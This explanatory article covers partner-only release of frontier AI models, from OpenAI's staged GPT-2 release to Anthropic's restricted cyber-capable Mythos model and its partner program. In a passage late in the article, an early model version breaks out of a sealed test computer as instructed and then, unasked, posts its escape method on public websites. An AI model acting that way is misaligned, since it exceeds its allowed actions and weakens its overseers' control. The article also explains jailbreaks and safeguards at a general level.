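# Partner-only release of frontier AI models to vetted organizations

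## What partner-only release is and where it came from

Partner-only release means giving an AI model, or one of its abilities, only to organizations the developer has selected, either before general release or instead of it. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In the best-known case, the American company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations in April 2026, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair software before attackers had equally capable tools. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had begun experimenting with the practice in 2019 and accounts for most of its early history.

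Partner-only release of a finished model falls between internal use, where only the developer's own staff run the model, and general release, where any customer who pays or registers can use it. Partners normally connect to the model on servers that the developer or its cloud provider runs, so the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. General release usually comes with safeguards against misuse, such as refusals trained into the model, monitoring and account bans. Open-weight release goes further than general release. Anyone can download the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. They can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

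Some of these arrangements are early access, in which partners get the model weeks or months before its general release. OpenAI gave its image generator DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022. More than 1.5 million people were using it by that September, when OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) announced open sign-up. Other arrangements are restricted access, in which the developer plans no general release, or releases only a version with the dangerous abilities blocked. Anthropic currently restricts access this way. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted organizations only, while the public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology.

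Early access is easier to distinguish from restricted access in hindsight than at the time. OpenAI once withheld a model without giving a release date, then published it nine months later. It also offered a "preview" of an ability that is still not open to everyone about three years after the first private tests.

Developers also have different motives for restricting release. A developer may want bug reports from real use, well-known customers to name on launch day, or the money from an exclusive license. Or it may think the model would do damage in the wrong hands. The motive affects what ends the restriction. A commercial restriction ends when the developer has enough servers to meet demand or the parties renegotiate the contract. A protective one ought to end when safeguards improve, when the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, or when rivals release the same thing and holding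 back no longer protects anyone. Outsiders can seldom be sure of the motive, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also attracts publicity. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's conduct in 2019 and finds elements of a publicity stunt in both, while granting that Anthropic's caution may be justified.

### From GPT-2 to Voice Engine

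On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any text in coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was worried people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the results, but expected that withholding the larger model would initially limit how many organizations did so and give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI sought only a delay, which is close to what Anthropic wanted from Mythos Preview seven years later.

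In May 2019 OpenAI replaced the refusal with what it called staged release, a plan to publish larger and larger versions with pauses between them to look for harm. The public got a version with 345 million parameters, and partners in AI and security research got the two bigger ones. In August OpenAI published the next larger version and named four research partners. Cornell University was studying whether readers fall for machine-written disinformation, and a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon was studying bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software can detect the model's output. OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models, so that other organizations could copy the arrangement.

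These partners received GPT-2 to study it, and their results informed OpenAI's decision to release it. Cornell found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, and OpenAI said that findings like this made it more cautious. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead. OpenAI released the model even though Middlebury had shown that extremists could tune it to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

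OpenAI released the full weights in November 2019, nine months after the first announcement, and reported no strong evidence of misuse up to then. By that point the restriction protected little, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI said it kept to its timetable anyway to give the field a test case of a full staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its own report that both the staging and the research agreements were worth repeating. But OpenAI was assessing its own decision, and an absence of misuse is equally consistent with the restriction having worked and with the danger never having been very large.

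OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, a far larger successor to GPT-2, to itself and sold access to the model. On 11 June 2020 it opened a private beta of an API, which let customers' software send text to the model on OpenAI's side and get text back. Participants included the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet, the discussion site Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. VentureBeat listed several other pilot customers, including the chatbot maker Replika, and reported that use was free for the first two months, for qualified customers only.

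OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons, both commercial and protective, for choosing an API over open release. It needed the income, and a model of that size was too expensive for most organizations to run themselves. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access, which it could not do with a published model. Before an application went live, the customer had to pass a review covering how open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse.

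The waitlist ended on 18 November 2021, after 17 months, and developers in supported countries could then sign up directly. OpenAI (2021) credited progress on safeguards: models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, review of applications and monitoring for misuse. Tens of thousands of developers were already using the platform, so ending the waitlist was a smaller change than the announcement suggested.

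On 22 September 2020, midway through the beta, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products and services. OpenAI (2020) told its API customers that nothing would change for them. Other companies could still pay to send text to the model and receive its answers, but only Microsoft held a license to the technology. Neither company cited safety as a reason for the deal, and the exclusivity ended through renegotiation rather than because of a safety finding. OpenAI wrote that under a later amendment to the partnership, Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

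When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, some customers were already using it. Fortune (2023) named the payments company Stripe, the education nonprofit Khan Academy and the language-learning company Duolingo. iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Set to Power Duolingo Max, Khan Academy* adds the bank Morgan Stanley, the government of Iceland, which was using the model to help preserve Icelandic, and Microsoft's Bing, whose chatbot had apparently been running on GPT-4 for some time. For text, the partners' lead was short. Subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT got the model on launch day. Other developers joined a waitlist, which OpenAI said was meant to balance capacity with demand, and in July OpenAI opened the model to all paying API customers (*GPT-4 API general availability*). The reasons for this early access were almost entirely commercial, since the partners supplied examples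 of use and computing capacity was what limited wider access.

OpenAI released GPT-4's ability to read images more slowly, giving it at first to a single partner, Be My Eyes, a Danish startup that connects blind and low-vision people to volunteers who describe things for them. According to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, a few of the startup's employees were testing an assistant built on the model in early February, before the public knew that GPT-4 existed. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision users tried the assistant between March and early August, and that the group had grown to 16,000 by September. It also reports that more than a thousand other early users had access over three months.

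The testers reported errors that the model stated with complete confidence, such as a dish that was not on the menu. Many also asked for descriptions of people's faces. Sighted people get this information by looking, but providing it raises problems of privacy and bias. As a compromise, OpenAI set out to let the Be My Eyes product describe faces without naming anyone. In OpenAI's own tests, the model as a whole refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person in a photograph. OpenAI released the model broadly on 25 September 2023, a little over six months after it launched GPT-4. The delay was useful in this case because OpenAI used the trial data to revise its tests, the model and the safeguards around it.

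Voice Engine is the one early case in which general release never came. It is a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022, began private tests with partners in late 2023, and told the public on 29 March 2024 in OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The post named five partners:

- Age of Learning, an education company that used it for voice-overs and for spoken replies to students;
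- HeyGen, which translated videos while keeping the speaker's own voice;
- Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers and gave them feedback in languages such as Swahili;
- Livox, whose app speaks for people who cannot;
- the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of the Lifespan health system, where doctors used the audio from a school-project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumor.

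About ten developers had access, The Japan Times (2024) reported. OpenAI had planned to accept up to 100 through applications but cut the number after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. The partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent, to get explicit permission from each speaker, and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored use.

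OpenAI restricted only Voice Engine's ability to copy new voices. The model was already producing the preset voices in ChatGPT, where millions of people could hear them. Anthropic took the same approach when it split Fable and Mythos.

This may not have given much protection. Fortune (2024) noted that a number of startups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public, and that New Hampshire authorities were investigating robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. OpenAI kept its own product out of such schemes, but fraudsters could use other companies' products. OpenAI has since loosened the restriction but not ended it. Voice Engine was still not widely available in June 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader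 access, but only for "eligible customers". OpenAI now lets any API customer create a voice from a written description, but copying a real voice still requires approval and a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent.

### The security terms

From 2019 to 2024, the fears were of fake news, spam and impersonation. In 2026 the main fear is hacking, and this changes the role of partners. Cornell could study GPT-2's propaganda but could not protect readers from it, whereas a software company with access to a model skilled at hacking can use it to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own products. Security professionals call such a skill dual-use because it can be used for both defense and attack.

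A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can abuse, an exploit is the code that abuses it, and a patch is the change that repairs it. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system used on servers, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The model also found a chain of bugs in the kernel, or core, of Linux that together gave it full control of the system. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that both now have patches. Several minor flaws can combine into a working exploit, which is a reason not to judge each flaw separately.

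Attackers and defenders do the same work to find a software flaw. Defenders must then confirm the flaw, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and get it onto every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one exploit and one unpatched machine. This is the case for giving defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability and attackers cannot yet use an equal one that lacks safeguards.

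Besides training a public model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer can run a classifier, a separate program that reads prompts and answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. The content filter that OpenAI offered to GPT-3 developers was an early example. A jailbreak is a way of getting answers despite these safeguards. Early jailbreaks often wrapped a forbidden request in a convoluted argument for ignoring the rules. Once GPT-4 could read images, people could put that argument in a screenshot, where text filters would miss it. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests, so it is far more serious than one that extracts a single answer.

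Blocking also hinders honest users. A question about a software flaw gives a classifier little evidence of why someone is asking. Security companies complained to OpenAI that its earlier models sometimes refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Developers have settled on trusted-access programs as the remedy. These ongoing programs give applicants who pass checks a model with fewer blocks in one field.

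Developers can't enforce refusals, classifiers or account bans once a model's weights are published. Anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals and run it without a classifier or an account. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the restricted model's partners lose their head start, however carefully the developer chose them.

### The releases of 2026

- February: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and begins the first pilot of its program Trusted Access for Cyber.
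- 7 April: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations and announces no plan for general release.
- 14 April: OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions on security work, to the most thoroughly verified users in Trusted Access for Cyber, as Axios reported.
- 9 June: Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on general release and gives Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners.
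- 26 June: OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 Sol.
- September: OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organizations.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists, and Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone else.

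## Why a developer withholds a model from the public

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, attributes the decision to withhold the model largely to its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced who else could use it. They first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems, a step the company had never taken before.

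Anthropic also tests its models for other dangers, but these seem to have mattered much less. It judged that the risk that someone would use the model to make new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though it was far from certain. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction either. Anthropic chose to impose it, so it was presumably also free to decide when to end it.

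### What Anthropic's tests found

Mythos Preview's ability to hack came with general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working unsupervised; Anthropic did not train it to hack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes simple tests in which researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to check.

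Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major web browser. They included the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for being unusually hard to attack, and the chain of Linux kernel bugs, which worked from an ordinary user account. Another flaw was 16 years old and was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Such tools typically try huge numbers of inputs and watch for a crash, whereas Mythos Preview could read the code and reason about what would break it.

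Standard benchmarks were less informative. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, the model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran on each of ten attempts, so the benchmark could no longer measure improvement. CyberGym, a harder benchmark, tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source projects from a description of each. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

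A gap of 16.5 points on CyberGym would hardly justify withholding a model. But CyberGym doesn't test whether a model can build a full attack or find flaws that nobody has described. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, therefore relied mainly on new tasks in real software.

Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026) report in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that it produced 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two. The test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic tested the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally confines it. When Anthropic turned the exercise into a formal benchmark, almost every success relied on the same two bugs, but Mythos Preview still did better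 than earlier models after Anthropic removed them.

Outside testers ran Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring whether a model can carry out a whole attack. It completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had finished it. Mythos Preview failed on a range that imitated industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small company networks on its own, provided their security was weak and nobody was actively defending them.

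Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic published better measurements. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploit building was one of the company's main reasons for the restriction, and that no public benchmark in April was hard enough to measure it. Academic researchers had since produced two that were. In ExploitBench, models attack V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, through 41 flaws that its makers have already patched. Mythos Preview was able to run any code it chose in 21 cases, which no other model did under the same conditions. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, a two-hour limit and most defenses switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the creators of ExploitBench checked the results.

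### Why partners, rather than everyone or no one

Anthropic already had classifiers that detected hacking requests and sorted them into three groups. Requests in the first group, such as writing a computer worm, have almost no innocent use. Those in the second, such as building exploits, have some innocent uses but a high potential for harm. Those in the third, such as looking for flaws, are mostly innocent. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block all requests in the first group and most in the second.

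Anthropic wrote that it still needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model first. The model's own refusals had improved, and attempts at misuse in Anthropic's adversarial tests succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6. But a rare failure matters more when the output is a working attack on a popular operating system. The blogger Zvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers exploits for essentially all the software on Earth.

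That claim is stronger than the test results support, since the model could not escape the sandbox, but even a much smaller supply would have caused serious damage. By June, Anthropic thought its safeguards were ready. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) describes the general release of Claude Fable 5.

Classifiers monitored the partners but did not block them. Defenders also need to build exploits, if only to prove that a flaw is real, so a filter strict enough for public release would have made the model less useful for the work Anthropic wanted done. Anthropic relied on its choice of partners, instead of a filter, to prevent misuse.

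Keeping the model fully secret would have avoided the risk of misuse by customers, but left software flaws for the next capable model to find. Anthropic could have kept the model in-house and reported flaws itself, as it did for some software, but much important code is private, and only its owners can scan it freely or repair it. Anthropic's partner program, Project Glasswing, let companies run the model on their own code as well as on open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for this.

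### The head-start argument

Anthropic's case for this arrangement depends on five premises:

1. Other developers, and eventually attackers, will soon have the same capability.
2. Defenders can use it before attackers do.
3. Defenders can repair the flaws they find in time.
4. The chosen organizations look after enough of the software that matters.
5. Access to the model, and knowledge of unrepaired flaws, stay inside the group.

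If all five assumptions hold, giving the model to partners first is better than releasing it to everyone or to no one. If the capability were not going to spread, Anthropic could have taken its time. If any of the other four is badly wrong, the delay protects far fewer people than it seems to.

The capability spread quickly. Anthropic wrote in April that this would not take long, and in May its forecast, by Cheng and colleagues, was that models of this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. In June the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quoted Schneier's estimate that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year. In July Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had approached the performance of the best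 American models. By September, according to Crosley's *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that an open-weight model had succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That was about five months after the launch and sooner than even the short end of the May forecast, so Anthropic was right to hurry, though its partners had less time than it expected.

The evidence that defenders got the capability first is stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI could not establish how big the lead was in finding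 flaws. Partners reported far more flaws than usual after April, but they were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

In April, attackers could probably already find many flaws with public models, but they lacked an equally good tool for exploiting them. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, so exploitation, the newest skill, was not the one they needed most, which complicates the head-start argument. It still helped them, because a model that can build a working exploit can show that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people the work of checking it. Epoch AI thinks that fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity may be most of what Mythos Preview adds to the search for flaws.

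The weakest premise seems to be that the flaws can be repaired in time. When Anthropic announced the model, 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. Some of that backlog was unavoidable, since the search had lasted only weeks. But Anthropic also wrote that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months, which would make a head start of months too short. Well-staffed teams can move fast. In April, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester. But few software projects have Mozilla's resources.

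A patch can also help attackers, because it points to a flaw that unpatched machines still have. ExploitBench closely approximates this situation by giving the model a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, then asking for an exploit. Mythos Preview achieved its 21 successes this way, and an attacker with an equally capable model could do the same with each new patch. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, developers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

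Anthropic said that its partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers around the world can target. This is plausible for operating systems, browsers and cloud services. Schneier and Lie worry about other systems, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. Mythos Preview is probably weaker on these, because models do best on code that resembles their training data. Its failure on the industrial range fits that explanation. But an attacker who knows the field could supply the missing expertise. Defenders would need both the model and specialists, and the roughly 50 organizations with access cannot employ all the relevant specialists.

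Little public evidence exists on leaks, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Partners never hold the weights, so they can leak their access to the model but not the model itself. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

Anthropic did, however, accidentally make public a draft blog post about Mythos before the launch. During a test, researchers told an early version of the model to break out of a sealed computer and contact them. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic says it has not seen such severe misbehavior from the final version, but it still urged partners not to use the model where its mistakes would be hard to reverse. Neither incident gave an outsider access to Mythos Preview, but they suggest that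 accidents are as much of a worry as theft.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Many critics thought the announcement was marketing. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes what he says is a seven-year routine of scaring people, attracting the press, and then releasing the model anyway. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, objects that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relies on 198 manual reviews. Security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of those reviews. That is a good result, but Schneier and Lie called the published examples a highlight reel and pointed out that outsiders could not tell how often the model had flagged sound code.

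Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing security tools. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf argues that withholding the model improves the company's image while preventing independent experts from checking its claims. The lack of independent checking is a real drawback of partner-only release, because anyone can test a developer's claims about a published model.

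Some outsiders tested Mythos Preview, and their results mostly supported Anthropic. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called it a step up over earlier frontier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The security company XBOW (2026) tested models on old versions of open-source applications with known flaws and judged Mythos Preview a major advance, especially when it could read the source code. A later British test found that GPT-5.5, which was on general release, was comparable to Mythos, and Schneier (2026) drew attention to the result in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. But several early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Anthropic's model. Epoch AI found that the version partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

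So the charge of exaggeration fails for exploit building, though it has some force for finding flaws. It also overlooks that a company can benefit from a true warning. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes a commercial incentive unrelated to publicity. AI companies spend enormous sums on leading models, and open-source developers, mostly in China, then use the models' output to train cheap imitations. A model that only 50 organizations can use is harder to imitate. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to restrict access, but that isn't evidence that it invented the danger.

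### Could smaller models do the same?

The most widely cited technical objection came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that AISLE isolated the relevant code for some of Anthropic's showcase flaws and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model, and that many cheap models searching everywhere can find more flaws than one expensive model searching only where flaws seem likely.

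Much of the difficulty lies in finding the right few lines among hundreds of thousands of files, and giving a model only the relevant code removes that step. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also hinted at the kind of error to look for. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security company Semgrep tried the experiment without such help. It pointed Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and some open models at the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities, but none identified either flaw.

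AISLE's small models also raised false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort tested several of them on the repaired FreeBSD code, and only one correctly identified it as safe every time. Fort acknowledges these limits and says the experiments do not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

Fort has better evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, and when they ran Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability. AISLE then scanned the corrected code with its full system and found six real vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had missed. This is only one heavily audited project, and AISLE has a product to sell. Schneier, who cited AISLE's research against Anthropic, is apparently an adviser to AISLE. Still, the result shows that a good system built on other models can sometimes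 beat Mythos Preview at finding flaws, though not that it can match Mythos Preview at turning flaws into attacks, the ability that most worried Anthropic.

### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

A more mundane explanation is that Anthropic could not serve the model to everyone. Demand for its products already exceeded its server capacity, and reliability had slipped. A draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally published, quoted by The Information, said that Mythos was very expensive to serve and that the company would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release." Dave Lee's 2026 column *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* reports that Anthropic replied that safety was its only motive.

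That is hard to accept in full, because the draft indicates that Anthropic saw cost as an obstacle to general release in its planning, whatever it decided later. But a shortage of servers doesn't explain the form the restriction took. A company that is only short of capacity can start a waitlist, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or raise prices. Anthropic limited the model to cybersecurity work, picked organizations that maintain important software and offered to cover much of their bill. Both reasons were probably real, and the shortage meant that Anthropic gave up less by being cautious.

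### What about everyone outside the group?

Even if Anthropic was honest about its reasons, the restriction leaves most organizations without the tool, and they had no say in the decision. Schneier and Lie object that a private company is deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure get protected first. If the company overlooks the software in a hospital or a power grid, people who were never consulted will suffer the consequences.

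Outsiders get some benefit from a partner-only release. When a partner fixes a flaw in Linux or a browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and promised a public report on the project within 90 days. A general release in April would have given the model to a hospital and its attackers on the same day, and the hospital probably has fewer people to put to work on it than the attackers do.

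Schneier and Lie want independent audits, published figures on the models' overall performance, and funded access for academics and specialists in neglected fields such as medical devices, but they do not ask for a general release. Anthropic would give up little of the head start by allowing audits and publishing figures. Wider access would put more of it at risk, because each additional user is another possible source of a leak. Fort worries that talk of a uniquely powerful restricted model will discourage organizations from using the AI security tools they can already get. A regional bank outside the group could do worse by waiting for access to Mythos Preview than by starting with a weaker model.

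## Choosing partners by invitation

Companies could not apply to join Project Glasswing. Anthropic decided whom to invite, and on launch day Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) described a "handpicked group of tech and cybersecurity companies". Anthropic named 11 of them on 7 April 2026:

- three companies with large cloud businesses: Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft;
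- four makers of chips, devices or network equipment: Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA;
- two security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks;
- one bank, JPMorganChase;
- one nonprofit, the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and many other open-source projects.

Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. A few became known later through their results. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* mentions Mozilla and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. All 11 named partners were American, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald.

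### The June expansion and the criteria

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is the closest thing to a published set of criteria for choosing partners. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new partners were companies or nonprofits whose code many other organizations rely on. Others came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

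The figure of 100 million can't be a strict threshold, since it applies to most partners but not all, and Anthropic did not explain how it counts the people affected. The figure also favors software suppliers over software users. A water utility in a small city could never affect 100 million people, but the company that makes its control system might.

An organization that wanted to join could not tell from what Anthropic had published whether it qualified. Anthropic has never published a full list of members, a method for scoring candidates or a way to appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the June group. Anthropic's announcement of that group did not describe the security requirements. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, told The New York Times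 that a company's power to restrict access by "opaque and unappealable" criteria should be a real concern.

One argument for keeping the names private is security. Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, warned in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) that organizations with access become high-value targets. But Beals wanted more transparency, and the argument covers only the names, because an attacker would learn very little from a scoring method.

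### Which reported members are confirmed

Because Anthropic did not name the June group, outsiders have had to piece it together from the members' own announcements and from leaks. The evidence varies a lot:

- SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, announced its own membership, according to Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative*.
- South Korea's Science Ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had joined, according to Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*.
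- For Samsung Electronics and the memory-chip maker SK hynix, the evidence is press reports. Stockopedia attributes their inclusion to the Financial Times, and Herald Business also lists both as members.
- Unnamed sources told CyberScoop that the security company Netskope and the data-management company Rubrik were in the group.
- Nozomi Networks, which specializes in the security of industrial equipment, joined in July, as reported by Tarre (2026), in *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security*.
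- NATO's membership is the least certain. SiliconANGLE repeated a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

That report was premature about ENISA, which is a reason to be careful about NATO too. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) said only that Anthropic was going to let ENISA join. An ENISA source told Agence Europe that access "has not yet been confirmed". According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides were still negotiating terms, including how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems.

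ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, more than three months after the offer and five months after the launch, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported. But it got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. Version 5.1 already existed when ENISA received Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

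American export controls closed Anthropic's newest models to foreign users for part of June. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reports that the shutdown lasted 18 days, so the controls explain only a small part of the delay. Counting ENISA as a member from June would therefore overstate how much help European defenders had that summer.

### Who was left out or came late

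The most surprising absence in April was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps banks, power plants and other critical services defend themselves. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CISA still had no access two weeks after the launch, although the National Security Agency was using the model and a Commerce Department testing center reportedly had it too.

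It is unclear whether Anthropic or the government was responsible. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether the turmoil there had slowed its efforts to get access. The White House had also ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military and surveillance uses, though a judge temporarily blocked the order in late March. The national cyber director, a White House official, was among those negotiating access for civilian agencies.

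CISA got full access in June, about two months after the launch. Even then, the White House had not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model, an official told Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). Security teams at critical services often look to CISA to share warnings and decide what to fix first, so the delay affected many organizations that had no access of their own.

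Companies that supply or run operational technology, the equipment that controls pumps, turbines and other machinery, also complained. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) cites four people familiar with the discussions, one of whom said that whoever decided on initial access "weren't thinking in those terms". The omission was hard to justify, because hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted such equipment in several American industries. Owners of these systems also needed an early start more than most because repairs are slow. Operators can't easily take the systems offline and often depend on aging equipment that only the vendor controls.

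Britain was the only foreign country with access in the first weeks, through its AI Security Institute. Germany's cybersecurity agency got only a meeting with Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. The European Commission met the company at least three times without agreeing on how to share the model.

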